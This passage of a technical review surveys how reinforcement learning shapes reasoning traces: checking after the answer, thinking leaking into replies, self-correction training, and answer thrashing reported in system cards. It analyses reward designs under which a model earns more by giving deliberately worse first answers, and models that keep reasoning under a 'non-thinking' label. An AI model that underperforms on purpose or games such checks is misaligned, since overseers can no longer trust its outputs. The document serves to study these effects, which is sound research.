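Here ψ is the change in the model's weights that would make sentence *s* more likely, *A* is the response's advantage, *Z* is the number of sentences that count toward training, and 𝔼 is an average over sampled responses. The first sum covers the work up to the right answer, the second covers everything after it, and both have the same multiplier.

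In the earlier trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the first sum ends with "so it's 47", and the second sum includes the line "Let me check: 33 + 20 − 6 = 47". If the response has a positive advantage, training reinforces that line as much as the step that found the answer.

The formula doesn't by itself imply that checking will increase. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so a habit that is equally common in right and wrong responses gains nothing overall. Take the earlier group of 16, with 4 right responses at +1.73 and 12 wrong ones at −0.58. If a closing check appears in 3 of the right responses and 9 of the wrong ones, the pushes cancel. If it appears in 3 of the right ones and only 6 of the wrong ones, the net push is about +1.7, and the check becomes more common. (This ignores differences in length.)

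Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, following DeepSeek's method for R1-Zero. They found that right responses repeated their final answer more often than wrong responses to the same problem, and that a slight difference was already present when training began. As accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose, words associated with checking became more frequent both before and after the right answer first appeared.

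Both trends appear in the model's answers to one problem, which is to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. Early in training, the model worked out 3 hours and 24 minutes but then gave 344 as its answer. Later it converted the time correctly and gave 204. Later still, it gave 204, added a verification section, and gave 204 again.

GRPO can reinforce repeating an answer even when the repetition doesn't help. A model that finds the right answer early has plenty of room left to repeat it, while one that keeps getting different results is less likely to repeat any of them, so repetition can be a by-product of success. An outcome reward does discourage late checks that turn a right answer into a wrong one, because those responses fail, but it doesn't penalize late checks that leave the answer unchanged.

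Calling such checks wasteful requires some hindsight, though, because the program that finds *k*\* has the reference answer, which the model lacks. A model that learned never to check would also lose the corrections that follow wrong answers. Wei and colleagues don't assume that everything after *k*\* is redundant.

### Editing the training responses

To remedy this, they show the model a shorter version of its own response during training. Starting from *k*\*, they add the words "Final Answer" after each sentence in turn and let the model finish. They cut the trace at the first point where the model gives the right answer and ends its reasoning, then have it write a new final response. If that response is also right, the edited version joins the group with a score of 1. Unedited right responses score 0, and wrong ones score −1.

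If a group has four right responses and each gets a successful edit, the mean score and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the edits get an advantage of +1 and the originals −1. Without a correction, this would penalize the useful work at the start of each original, which is identical to the start of its edit. Wei and colleagues therefore leave that shared part of the original out of the loss, so the penalty applies only to what came after the cut.

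If the original had reached the right answer and then ended with a wrong one, the edit also removes the answer loss.

They tried this on three models that already reasoned at length. The table gives the average trace length in tokens and the accuracy over three AIME editions, graduate-level science questions and programming problems.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | With editing |
|---|---|---|---|
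| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 17,407 tokens, 71.8% | 16,739 tokens, 71.5% | 12,545 tokens, 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13,609 tokens, 63.6% | 13,365 tokens, 63.2% | 10,572 tokens, 63.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 14,572 tokens, 80.8% | 13,238 tokens, 78.7% | 10,979 tokens, 79.8% |

Editing shortened the traces by 22% to 28%, and accuracy changed by a point or less. On a selection of AIME problems, most of the reduction was in the text after the right answer. Traces for programming problems shortened by only 8% to 17%, perhaps because all the training problems were mathematical. Kang and colleagues shortened traces somewhat more by cutting Qwen3-8B off at its first detected answer, but accuracy fell by 3.8 points. The benchmarks differ, but a model that has learned where to stop may do better than one that an outside program interrupts.

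In this experiment, ordinary GRPO made the traces slightly shorter for all three models. The evidence that GRPO increases late checking therefore comes from the run that started with a base model, and the effect may fade or reverse in models that already check a lot. How much shorter the edited model's traces became depends partly on when training stopped. Wei and colleagues picked the first version of that model whose traces were short enough under a preset rule, whereas they normally took the other models after 100 steps.

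They also tried cutting off the reasoning without first testing whether the model was ready to answer. Accuracy fell and the final response got longer, apparently because the model finished its reasoning in the response.

### Training with thinking switched off

Reasoning can move into the final response on a much larger scale. Some models, including the Qwen3 series, have a setting that turns thinking off. The prompt then contains an empty reasoning section, and the model is supposed to answer directly. Developers sometimes apply RL in this setting and report that the model has improved at answering without a reasoning trace.

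Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, argue that much of this improvement comes from the model starting to think anyway. They trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO on mathematics problems, with thinking off, and tested them on 90 AIME problems. For Qwen3-8B:

| | Thinking off, before RL | Thinking off, after RL | Thinking on, before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
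| Accuracy | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Tokens per response | 2,700 | 7,200 | 16,000–18,000 |
| Reflection words per response | 1.3 | 13.0 | about 120–130 |

The reflection words include "wait", "hmm", "actually" and phrases such as "let me check". Their number increased tenfold because responses became 2.7 times as long and the words became almost four times as frequent for a given length of text. Reflection words also increased in the smaller models, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model went only from 1.2 to 3.3.

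A model could write this way because it had learned something new that merely resembles its thinking mode. To test this, Zhu and colleagues had the original model read the same text with thinking on and off, and identified eight main directions in which its activations differed. Then, while the RL-trained model wrote its answers, they replaced its activations with the original model's only along those directions.

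The swap lowered the RL-trained model's accuracy from 0.411 to 0.244, removing 75% of its gain over the original model, which scored 0.189 in the same test. Reflection words fell from 13.0 to 3.9. The opposite swap, from the RL-trained model into the original one, transferred half of the gain. Replacing eight other directions, along which the original model's activations varied most, removed only 22% of the gain.

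These percentages come from two attempts at each problem. In 180 responses, RL added 40 right answers and the swap removed 30 of them, so the exact share of the gain that was lost is uncertain. But Zhu and colleagues found the eight directions without using the RL-trained model. The gain therefore depended heavily on a distinction the original model already made.

They also exaggerated the effect of training by multiplying the changes it had made to the model's weights. With the changes tripled, 51% of responses contained the marker that ends the reasoning section, although the prompt had already closed that section. The original model never wrote the marker in 1,260 responses with thinking off. Multiplying the changes raised accuracy to at most 0.72, below the 0.74 that the original model reached with thinking on.

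Their proposed cause resembles the credit problem that Wei and colleagues describe. Among responses to the same question, correct ones looked slightly more like thinking mode than incorrect ones. A single GRPO step moved the model's activations toward thinking mode, and shuffling the advantages within each group removed the effect. In this case, though, the thinking style probably helps the model answer correctly, since the same model is far more accurate with thinking on.

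An unsuitable prompt can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five benchmarks when they gave it only the question, but 7.9% when they used DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero. RL with that template raised the average to roughly 40%, a gain of about 32 points. About 25 of those points were ability that the template had suppressed.

Zhu and colleagues studied models already trained to reason, so their result doesn't directly apply to R1-Zero, whose training started from a base model.

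### Revisions in the visible reply

With thinking off, everything the model writes is part of the final response, so the user sees the 13 reflection words and any answers the model states and then drops. The reply can look like the earlier one that gives 53 before 47, and a grader has to handle both numbers. Zhu and colleagues scored the last boxed answer.

The incentive to reason in the reply is stronger when training gives extra reward for answers without thinking. AutoThink, an earlier method, does this to teach models to skip the trace on easy questions. It counts any response that begins with the marker that ends the reasoning section as non-thinking. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model from the first stage of that training on AIME 2024. Its supposedly non-thinking responses averaged 10,845 tokens, and its thinking ones 11,976. In one example,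 the model wrote the marker at once, went on reasoning with "Wait" and "Alternatively", and then wrote the marker again.

Gan and colleagues set a separate length limit for non-thinking responses to each question. The limit is twice the length of what the model writes after its reasoning section when it does think, and they penalize responses that exceed it. Their models used about half as many tokens as before training and were more accurate. Such a limit leaves room for a short correction, so it reduces revision in the reply but doesn't rule it out.

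JetBrains, which makes programming tools, penalized the wording itself. Its Mellum 2 model has a Thinking version that writes a trace and an Instruct version that is supposed to answer directly. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes an early RL run in which the Instruct version began to reason in its replies. One mathematics response contained the line "Wait, let me check online or think again."

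They then reduced the reward for correct answers according to how many trigger words, such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm", the response contained. This lets GRPO distinguish between correct responses, which it can't do when the reward depends only on the answer. Near the end of training, mathematics responses averaged 0.6 trigger words with the penalty and 7.3 without it.

The model seems to have written much less with the penalty, so the drop is probably not explained only by the model avoiding the words while keeping the reasoning. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less than the number per response, from 0.75 to 0.21. Dividing the averages gives responses of very roughly 9,700 characters without the penalty and 2,900 with it.

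With the penalty in place, the Instruct version's average on the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions still rose from 29.9% to 41.7% during RL. Kojic and colleagues don't report accuracy for the run without the penalty, so it's not clear whether the penalty lowered it. Their training formula leaves out both divisions that Liu and colleagues criticized, so the length bias can't explain why the replies filled up with reasoning.

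### Words, repeated answers and changed answers

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro saw no rise in reasoning shifts over the course of RL, which seems hard to square with a tenfold increase in reflection words. But these are counts of different things. Suppose that early in training, a model writes 53, then "Wait", then 47, and stops. Later it does the same but adds "Let me check" and "Let me verify", and gets 47 both times. The number of reflection phrases has gone from one to three and the number of repeated answers from zero to two, while the number of changed answers is still one.

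The two extra checks would not count as reasoning shifts either, because they don't change the model's plan. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tracks models through RL and compares both kinds of measure, using a count of reflection keywords and GPT-4o's labels for behaviors such as backtracking.

The experiments also differ in ways that would affect any of these counts. The study of shifts relied mostly on a small model that training barely improved, and the study's token limit in mathematics left few tokens for extra checking. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model also changed least. Their larger models needed only 67 training steps, but they already had a thinking mode they could return to. R1-Zero had no such mode and took thousands of steps to develop its use of "wait".

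Kang and colleagues counted stated answers only in finished models, so their survey can't show what changed during training. Running their extractor on successive versions of one model, saved as it trains, would show this.

Word counts can also miss real revision. Late in training, the Qwen model that Gandhi and colleagues taught to play Countdown stopped writing comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". It still tried one solution after another until it found the right one, but it no longer wrote an assessment of each attempt.

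## Can a model be trained to revise well?

Training can make a model better at revising when a second prompt asks it to reconsider its answer, though much of the gain comes from changing fewer correct answers. For revision within a single trace, the best method so far improved accuracy by half a point to four points over ordinary reinforcement learning (RL).

Ordinary RL seems to teach little revision. Kang and colleagues compared two open-weight models before and after RL. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of first candidate answers rose by 7.7 points, but the contribution of later text to accuracy grew by only 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. After RL, there were fewer wrong first answers left to fix, so even a steady contribution from the later text implies slightly better revision.

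### Paying for improvement

One remedy is to reward the model for improving its answer. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong, and let *a* be the size of a bonus for improvement:

$$R = r_2 + a(r_2 - r_1)$$

| First answer | Second answer | Reward | With *a* = 1 | With *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + *a* | 2 | 11 |
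| Right | Wrong | −*a* | −1 | −10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With any positive bonus, a response that is wrong and then right earns more than one that is right twice. A model that can solve 80% of a set of problems earns an average reward of 0.8 if it gives the right answer to those at once and keeps it. If it always writes a wrong answer first and then the right one, its average is 1.6 with *a* = 1 and 8.8 with *a* = 10. Training makes such responses more common because they score higher, even if the model has no intention to cheat.

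Whether a right first answer still pays depends on how well the model revises. Suppose the reward counts toward both answers, and the model has a fix rate *f* and a break rate *b*. A right first answer then earns (1 + *a*)(1 − *b*) − *a* on average, and a wrong one earns (1 + *a*)*f*. The right one earns more only if

$$f + b < \frac{1}{1+a}$$

The limit is 0.5 for *a* = 1 and about 0.09 for *a* = 10. A model that gets better at fixing mistakes can therefore cross the limit during training, and after that, giving worse first answers increases its reward.

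In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that when they rewarded a small model only for the difference *r*₂ − *r*₁, training often raised the reward by lowering *r*₁. Under that reward, a right first answer can never earn more than a wrong one.

The reward they settled on was *r*₂ − ½*r*₁, which is half of the reward in the table with *a* = 1. It still pays 1 for wrong then right and only 0.5 for right twice. Even so, first answers held up. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the trained Qwen2.5-1.5B got 45.0% of its first programs right and 54.2% of its second ones. The original model, when shown three examples, got 43.8% and 44.6%. The trained model's fix rate was 20% and its break rate 4%, a sum of 0.24, which may explain why right first answers still paid. (The calculation is approximate because their reward also gives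 credit for passing some of the tests.)

### SCoRe

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, a Google DeepMind method that is the usual starting point for this research. The model answers a question, gets a prompt saying that there might be an error in its solution, and answers again. The prompt is the same whether or not the first answer was right.

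Plain RL on the second answer didn't teach revision. Both answers improved, but the gap between them didn't grow, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it. SCoRe uses two training stages to avoid this:

1. Only the second answer earns a reward. A penalty keeps the first answer's probabilities close to the original model's, so the model can improve its reward only by revising.
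2. Both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns the bonus *a*(*r*₂ − *r*₁), with *a* = 10.

SCoRe credits the bonus only to the second answer. The first answer is already fixed by then, and its text is rewarded only for being right. If the bonus counted toward both answers, a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn a reward of 11, while two right answers would earn only 2, including the point for the first answer.

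The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition problems from MATH.

| Training | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| RL on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

The headline gain of 15.6 points is the change in the accuracy gap between the first and second answers, from −11.2 to +4.4. Most of the gain comes from keeping right answers. The original model turned right answers into wrong ones on 15.8% of all problems, and the trained model did so on 1.4%. That drop accounts for 14.4 of the 15.6 points, and fixing more wrong answers accounts for the other 1.2.

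A fairer comparison is between SCoRe's second answers and the first answers of the model trained on single answers. SCoRe's were better by 2.6 points, or 13 problems, but required a second response. Kumar and colleagues also tested whether it was better to use extra responses for revisions or for fresh attempts. Taking the most common answer from 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while doing the same with 16 solutions, each revised once, raised it by 10.5. This is good evidence that the revisions were better than fresh attempts. Tao and colleagues did not find this in models without such training.

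On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, SCoRe raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.0 Pro's second answers from 56.7% to 64.6%. First-answer accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems, so there is little sign that the model learned to give worse first answers to earn the bonus for improvement.

The method is harder to use on very small models. Cho and colleagues found that the first stage collapsed on Qwen2.5-1.5B. When that model's second program was wrong, it was almost identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. They suspect that penalizing changes to the first answer also stops this model from changing the second.

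### Protecting the first answer

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, also report seeing models make their first answers worse, but give no figures. They train a model to defend or abandon an answer when it is challenged. The model answers, and the same model argues against that answer in a separate context. The model then judges the argument and answers again.

Their reward gives 1 point for a right first answer, 1 for a right final answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling. A right final answer earns 2 points instead if the first answer and the challenger's were both wrong. The reward also penalizes abandoning a right answer and rejecting a right challenge. A response that is right both times, with a correct ruling, earns 2.4, and one that goes from wrong to right earns at most 2.4, so starting with a wrong answer gives no advantage. More generally, a bonus for correcting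 a wrong first answer doesn't favor starting wrong if the reward for a right first answer is at least as large as the bonus.

They also retrained SCoRe on two open-weight models and measured first-answer accuracy on nine benchmarks. It rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma-2 9B, but Gemma reached 37.0% when trained for accuracy alone. SCoRe's results on Gemma varied a lot between training runs, and its first stage keeps first answers close to the untrained model's for half the training. Still, the gap shows why first answers should be compared with those of a model trained only for accuracy, since a comparison with the untrained model can hide a loss.

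Training on challenges made both Qwen3-8B and Gemma much less likely to change their answers when challenged. Abbasloo and Cheng gave every version of Qwen3-8B the same first answers and challenges. The model trained on them kept its right answer against a wrong challenge 89.4% of the time, up from 53.4%, but it ended on the right answer after a right challenge 58.3% of the time, down from 84.0%. The average of the two rates rose by 5.1 points for Qwen3-8B and 17.2 points for Gemma. SCoRe left Qwen3-8B's average almost unchanged, so learning to revise on request may not help a model judge an argument against its answer.

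### Learning from known failures

Other methods tell the model that it has failed, which makes the task easier. *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) gives a model several attempts, tells it after each one whether it was right, and stops at the first success. A wrong first answer earns no bonus in this method, because the aim is only to succeed by the last attempt.

One study found that rewarding each right attempt equally puts too much weight on early ones, because an early success matters only if the later attempts would have failed. Its method therefore multiplies each attempt's training signal by the estimated chance that all later attempts fail. With two attempts, if 30% of second attempts succeed, the first attempt gets a weight of 0.7. On MATH with two attempts, this solved more problems than either equal weights or a single reward for the whole sequence, mainly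 through better second attempts. But the model never has to decide whether to keep a right answer, because the process stops once it gives one.

In *ScRPO*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) collect a model's wrong solutions during ordinary GRPO training. Every five steps, they show the model some of these in a new prompt, tell it that the solution failed, and have it write an analysis and a corrected solution. If the correction is right, they reward only the analysis. They choose problems that the model solves between 33% and 66% of the time.

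Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 64.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 74.6% to 77.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model. With GRPO, the models reached 62.5% and 76.4%, respectively. These scores are for ordinary answers, so they show that the models got better at solving problems, but not necessarily at revising. Every solution the models had to correct in training was wrong, so the training also included no examples of a right answer to leave alone.

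### Credit within one trace

GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage, so training a model to revise within a trace requires a way to reward some parts and not others. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, do this with a method called DASH. They find candidate answers by matching phrases such as "the answer is", check each one against the reference, and treat the text between two candidates as a segment. A segment gets a positive advantage if it ends in a right answer and a negative one if it ends in a wrong answer.

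Suppose the earlier trace about multiples of 3 and 5 goes from 53 to 47 and then back to 53. GRPO would discourage the whole trace. DASH would encourage the step to 47 and discourage the step back. The penalty for the step back grows with the length of the segment, up to three times its starting size. If the trace had repeated 47 instead, each repetition would have earned less than the one before.

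A trace with answer loss also earns partial credit, and earns more if the model changed the right answer late. This could reward a model for listing guesses, since one may be right, although the penalties on wrong segments discourage this.

Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model from Nvidia, and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. Their controls included Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's length bias, and a version of GRPO with a bonus for short correct answers.

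| Training | Average accuracy | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.65% | 46.1% |
| GRPO | 56.95% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with a bonus for brevity | 56.88% | 45.9% |
| GRPO with DASH | 57.48% | 47.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.13% | 50.3% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 59.45% | 47.5% |

DASH raised GRPO's score by 0.5 points and Dr. GRPO's by 1.3. On two other models, it raised GRPO's score by 1.5 and 4.1 points. With Dr. GRPO, DASH raised the score by 4.1 points on one benchmark but lowered it by 2.8 on AIME 2025, where Lee and colleagues still claim the best result.

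They also removed four parts of the method one at a time. Removing the partial credit lowered the average most, to 54.6%, and all four reduced versions scored below plain GRPO. Either the parts depend heavily on one another or differences of this size are partly noise.

Traces with DASH recovered from wrong candidate answers more often on AIME problems, which is the most direct sign of better revision. They were no shorter than traces with Dr. GRPO, so the model hadn't learned to stop sooner. Wei and colleagues' editing method shortens traces but hardly changes accuracy.

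### Fine-tuning on traces with more reflection

A model can also be trained to reproduce another model's traces. Kang and colleagues tested whether models learn more from traces with more reflection. They took traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B, cut each one at its first candidate answer, at its second, and so on up to its sixth, and had the model that wrote the trace continue from each cut with a final response. This gave six training sets, which they trimmed to 28 million tokens each.

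They then fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set made from Qwen3-8B's traces. Averaged over both models, accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the six-candidate set than on the one-candidate set. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later reflection for only 0.3, although the models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace.

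With the number of tokens held equal, the one-candidate set had 6,754 questions and the six-candidate set had 3,405. Fewer questions should normally be a handicap, so this difference probably doesn't explain the gain. But the six-candidate examples were also about twice as long and showed several derivations for each question. Kang and colleagues suggest that training on different routes to the same answer helped the models solve new problems. Training on six separate solutions per question, without reflection, would test that explanation.

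The experiment is a weaker test of whether models can learn to correct themselves. It included only traces that ended with the right answer and stated it more than six times. In such traces, the model often confirms its answer and probably rarely corrects it.

In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues used about 6,000 problems, each with one trace that contained a corrective revision and one in which every candidate was right. They varied the share of corrective traces in the training data from 0% to 100%. Accuracy showed no trend, and neither did the chance that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one, which stayed between 4% and 6%. One possible reason is that a model trained on a corrective trace learns to reproduce the mistake as well as the correction.

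### How reliable must the checking be?

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, prove that even poor checking can help under simple assumptions. In their setup, a model solves a problem in *n* steps, and each step is right with probability μ. The model checks every step and tries again if it rejects one. It wrongly rejects a right step with probability *e*₋ and wrongly accepts a wrong step with probability *e*₊. With unlimited retries, the chance that an accepted step is right is

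$$\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)e_+}$$

This is at least μ exactly when *e*₋ + *e*₊ ≤ 1. A checker that guesses at random has error rates that add to 1, so any checker better than chance helps. Suppose 90% of steps are right, and the checker rejects 40% of right steps and accepts 50% of wrong ones. The share of right steps then rises from 90% to 91.5%, and accuracy over ten steps from 35% to 41%.

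This condition seems much easier to satisfy than the earlier requirement that a model with 95% accuracy needs a fix rate 19 times its break rate. The two agree if every retry is an independent attempt with the same chance of success. At 95% accuracy, retries would then fix 95% of wrong answers and break only 5% of right ones, so the model would reach the factor of 19 without any skill at checking. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, and their wrong answers are concentrated on hard questions, so their retries do much worse.

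Yu and colleagues tested the idea by training transformers with 1 million, 4 million and 16 million parameters from scratch to multiply integers and solve Sudoku puzzles. The models used no natural language, and they learned to mark each step as right or wrong from a rule-based checker's labels. Learning to check steps also made the models better at producing them, and retrying helped as long as the models didn't reject too many correct steps. RL made reflection more frequent where the models could explore solutions effectively, but it did not reliably reduce their checking errors. It mostly improved performance on problems like those in training.

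### Skipping needless checks

Long and colleagues try to make the model skip checks that are unlikely to find an error, without changing its weights. They first collect the model's own traces and have GPT-5 mark each place where it rechecks an earlier result and whether the check corrected an error. They store these cases in a searchable record. When a small detector later detects that the model is starting a new recheck, the system looks up similar past cases. If most of those checks found no error, it inserts a short text telling the model to move on. The system does not interrupt changes of strategy.

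The method reduced token use by up to 20.3% across the models and benchmarks tested. Accuracy stayed about the same and rose slightly on some benchmarks. Kang and colleagues saved somewhat more tokens by stopping Qwen3-8B early, but accuracy fell.

The large majority of rechecks find no error, so a vote among past cases will favor skipping almost regardless of which cases the search returns. If 90% of the recorded checks were unnecessary, a majority of five random cases would favor skipping about 99% of the time. The record is therefore useful mainly if it identifies the few checks that would have caught a mistake.

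## What happens when the trace concludes one thing and the model writes another?

The final response probably repeats the trace's answer most of the time. The best-documented exceptions are what Anthropic calls "answer thrashing", in which a model repeatedly works out one answer but writes another, often complaining about its own mistake. Anthropic estimates that this happens in about one training transcript in 10,000. In other cases, the final response gives a different answer from the trace without comment. Published figures for these mismatches range from under 0.5% to over 60%, largely because researchers studied very different sets of traces.

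### A triangle with two areas

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes excerpts from a transcript in which the model has to find the area *S* of a triangle. The model reaches −½*S* = −12, which gives *S* = 24, but writes 48. It multiplies again, gets 24, and then gives 48 as its "final answer". It writes that it keeps typing 48 by accident, apologizes, and types 48 again. Later it suggests that a demon has possessed it and writes that it will put 48 in its response. The solution that follows derives *S* = 24 but puts 48 in the box.

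In an ordinary revision, the model gives some reason for preferring the new answer. Here the algebra supports 24 every time, and nothing in the printed text supports 48.

The printed parts of the trace contain eight changes of answer, four from 48 to 24 and four back. This would be one of the most heavily revised traces in any survey that counted transitions. Comparing the first candidate answer with the last would show no change, since both are 48. The trace is also a case of answer loss, because it reaches the correct answer, 24, and then abandons it.

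It is less clear that the trace and the response disagree. The last answer stated in the trace and the boxed answer are both 48, so a researcher who compared only those two would record a match. The working conflicts with the stated answer in both the trace and the final response.

### What the wrong label explains

Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems where the label used to assign training rewards was wrong. In the triangle problem, training had rewarded 48 more than the correct answer, 24. According to Anthropic, this seems to have created a conflict between an answer the model had internalized and its correct reasoning in the moment.

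The card gives no further detail about the training process. If the reward applied to every token in a response, as it does in GRPO, training would have reinforced correct algebra followed by a boxed 48 just as strongly as faulty algebra that led to 48. A model trained this way could learn to write 48 while still being able to derive 24.

Anthropic also looked inside the model for signs of a memorized answer. It used an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the *features* that contributed to it. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers have matched to a concept or behavior. The graph traced the answer 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. Anthropic then applied an *activation oracle*, a model that describes another model's activations in words, to a token in the problem statement. The description included the phrase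 "the standard answer is 48".

Both results fit memorization well, because 48 was present in the activations before the model did any algebra. As with the cosmetic revisions described earlier, the answer may have been settled from the start, and the repeated derivations of 24 had no lasting effect. But this evidence comes from a single transcript. A more direct test would be to suppress the "say 48" feature and see whether the model then writes 24. Comparing thrashing rates on problems with right and wrong labels would show how much of the thrashing the labels explain.

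Anthropic discusses thrashing mainly as a possible concern for the model's welfare, but says it is uncertain whether the concept of welfare applies. It found a feature for panic and anxiety that was active during thrashing, but also in many other long traces with no expressed distress. The feature was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, far more than the estimated share with thrashing, so it would be a poor way to detect thrashing.

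### Wrong numbers and wrong variable names

Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview gives a slightly different description of thrashing, in which the model "intends to say a certain word, but outputs a different one", recognizes the mistake, and repeatedly fails to correct it.

The web page *Answer Thrashing* describes the two examples in the card's figure. In one, the model keeps writing "81.0 mW" although it has worked out that the answer is 405 or 810 mW. In the other, it tries to type the name `UseDefaultIfEmpty` in code but produces `UseFieldNameByDefault` each time.

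The numerical example is less clear-cut than the triangle. The model had apparently not settled on 405 or 810, so some of the back-and-forth may have been ordinary uncertainty. And if 810 was the intended answer, the slip to 81.0 is only a misplaced decimal point.

The variable name matters more for the explanation because it isn't the answer to a problem, so a wrong answer label can't easily account for it. Anthropic therefore widened its account to say that wrong labels are not always the cause and that memorized sequences in general may produce the behavior. On this view, the triangle is a special case in which the memorized sequence was a wrong answer that training had rewarded.

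Anthropic reports a frequency "on the order of 0.01% of transcripts" and says it was about 70% lower in Mythos Preview's training than in Opus 4.6's. If the 0.01% refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%, or one transcript in 3,000. The card doesn't explain the drop, which could have come from cleaner labels or a different mix of training tasks.

In most cases, the model recovers and completes the task or gives the correct answer in the text the user sees. Occasionally it gives up and returns an empty answer, such as an empty list. The triangle example shows a third outcome, in which the model states a wrong answer in full.

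Anthropic also averaged the activations linked to emotion concepts over 40 cases. Activations for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. Those for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite. This pattern would help locate an episode within a transcript, but it doesn't show that the emotion concepts cause the thrashing. Anthropic acknowledges in the card for Claude Opus 4.8 that such measurements also respond to surface meaning, so the activations may partly reflect the angry wording.

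### Reversals in later models

Anthropic's May 2026 *System Card* for Opus 4.8 describes long runs of reversals during training, but of a different kind. In its example, the model is deciding which local hostnames a program should recognize. It chooses `localhost` and names ending in `.localhost`, and marks the decision "FINAL". It then adds `.local`, also as a final decision, goes back and forth several more times, and ends with its first choice.

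In the printed parts of the hostname trace, the model seems unable to decide, whereas in the triangle problem it kept deriving 24 and failed to write it. No simple calculation settles the choice of hostnames, as one does for the area of a triangle. A program that only counts changes of answer would give similar results for both kinds of trace.

Anthropic sampled 2,000 transcripts at regular intervals during training and had a language model judge their emotional tone. The judge classed 22% of Opus 4.8's episodes as frustrated, compared with 18% for Opus 4.7. Sustained uncertainty and outbursts of swearing were more common early in training than at the end. Because no part of training penalized the model for expressing them, Anthropic believes the uncertainty and frustration themselves decreased. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because training can change how a model words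 its reasoning without targeting the wording. For example, models come to write "wait" more often under outcome-reward RL.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, tracks training episodes with sustained uncertainty and at least ten reversals. It counts a reversal when the model commits to an answer and then changes it. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate of these episodes of any model measured. Responses with high uncertainty and repeated reversals were three to five times as likely as others to express distress.

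Anthropic estimates that broken or impossible tasks caused about 1% of the distress in this model's training. The rest came from tasks that were difficult or hard to verify. If wrong reference answers count as broken tasks, they explain very little of the distress. They could still explain a large share of thrashing, which is much rarer than distress.

The new measure includes ordinary indecision and leaves out short episodes, so it can't be compared with the earlier 0.01%. It also doesn't record whether the final response agreed with the trace, so a trace that reaches 24 once and is followed by a reply of 48 would count as having no reversals.

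### Quiet mismatches

A reply can differ from the trace for ordinary reasons. The model may make a mistake when converting or copying a result, as in Wei and colleagues' example of the timed walk. Models also usually pick each token at random from a distribution, which can cause the "stochastic misses" described earlier.

The lowest measured rate comes from a fine-tuning experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which models finished traces cut at a candidate answer. Fewer than 0.5% of the final responses gave a different answer from the candidate, and the researchers filtered those out.

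So a model that has just stated an answer and then has to finish nearly always repeats it. But these traces strongly favored that result. Every trace ended with the correct answer and repeated it many times, which selects for problems the model could solve and answers it kept confirming. The traces were also cut right after a candidate answer, so that answer was among the last things the model had written.

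The selection left out traces that ended with a wrong answer, traces with few stated answers, and traces that ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion. Mismatches seem more likely in all three. If traces of the selected kind made up 40% of a model's traces and had a mismatch rate of 0.5%, and the other 60% had a rate of 5%, the overall rate would be 3.2%. The experiment did not measure the rate in the excluded traces, which in this example accounts for almost all of the total.

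The high figures, by contrast, may overstate how common mismatches are. The counting study described earlier found a mismatch rate of 62%, but it sampled only traces that ended in a wrong answer. The chemistry study found mismatches in 31% to 64% of traces with at least one change, but many of these may arise only because intermediates were counted as answers.

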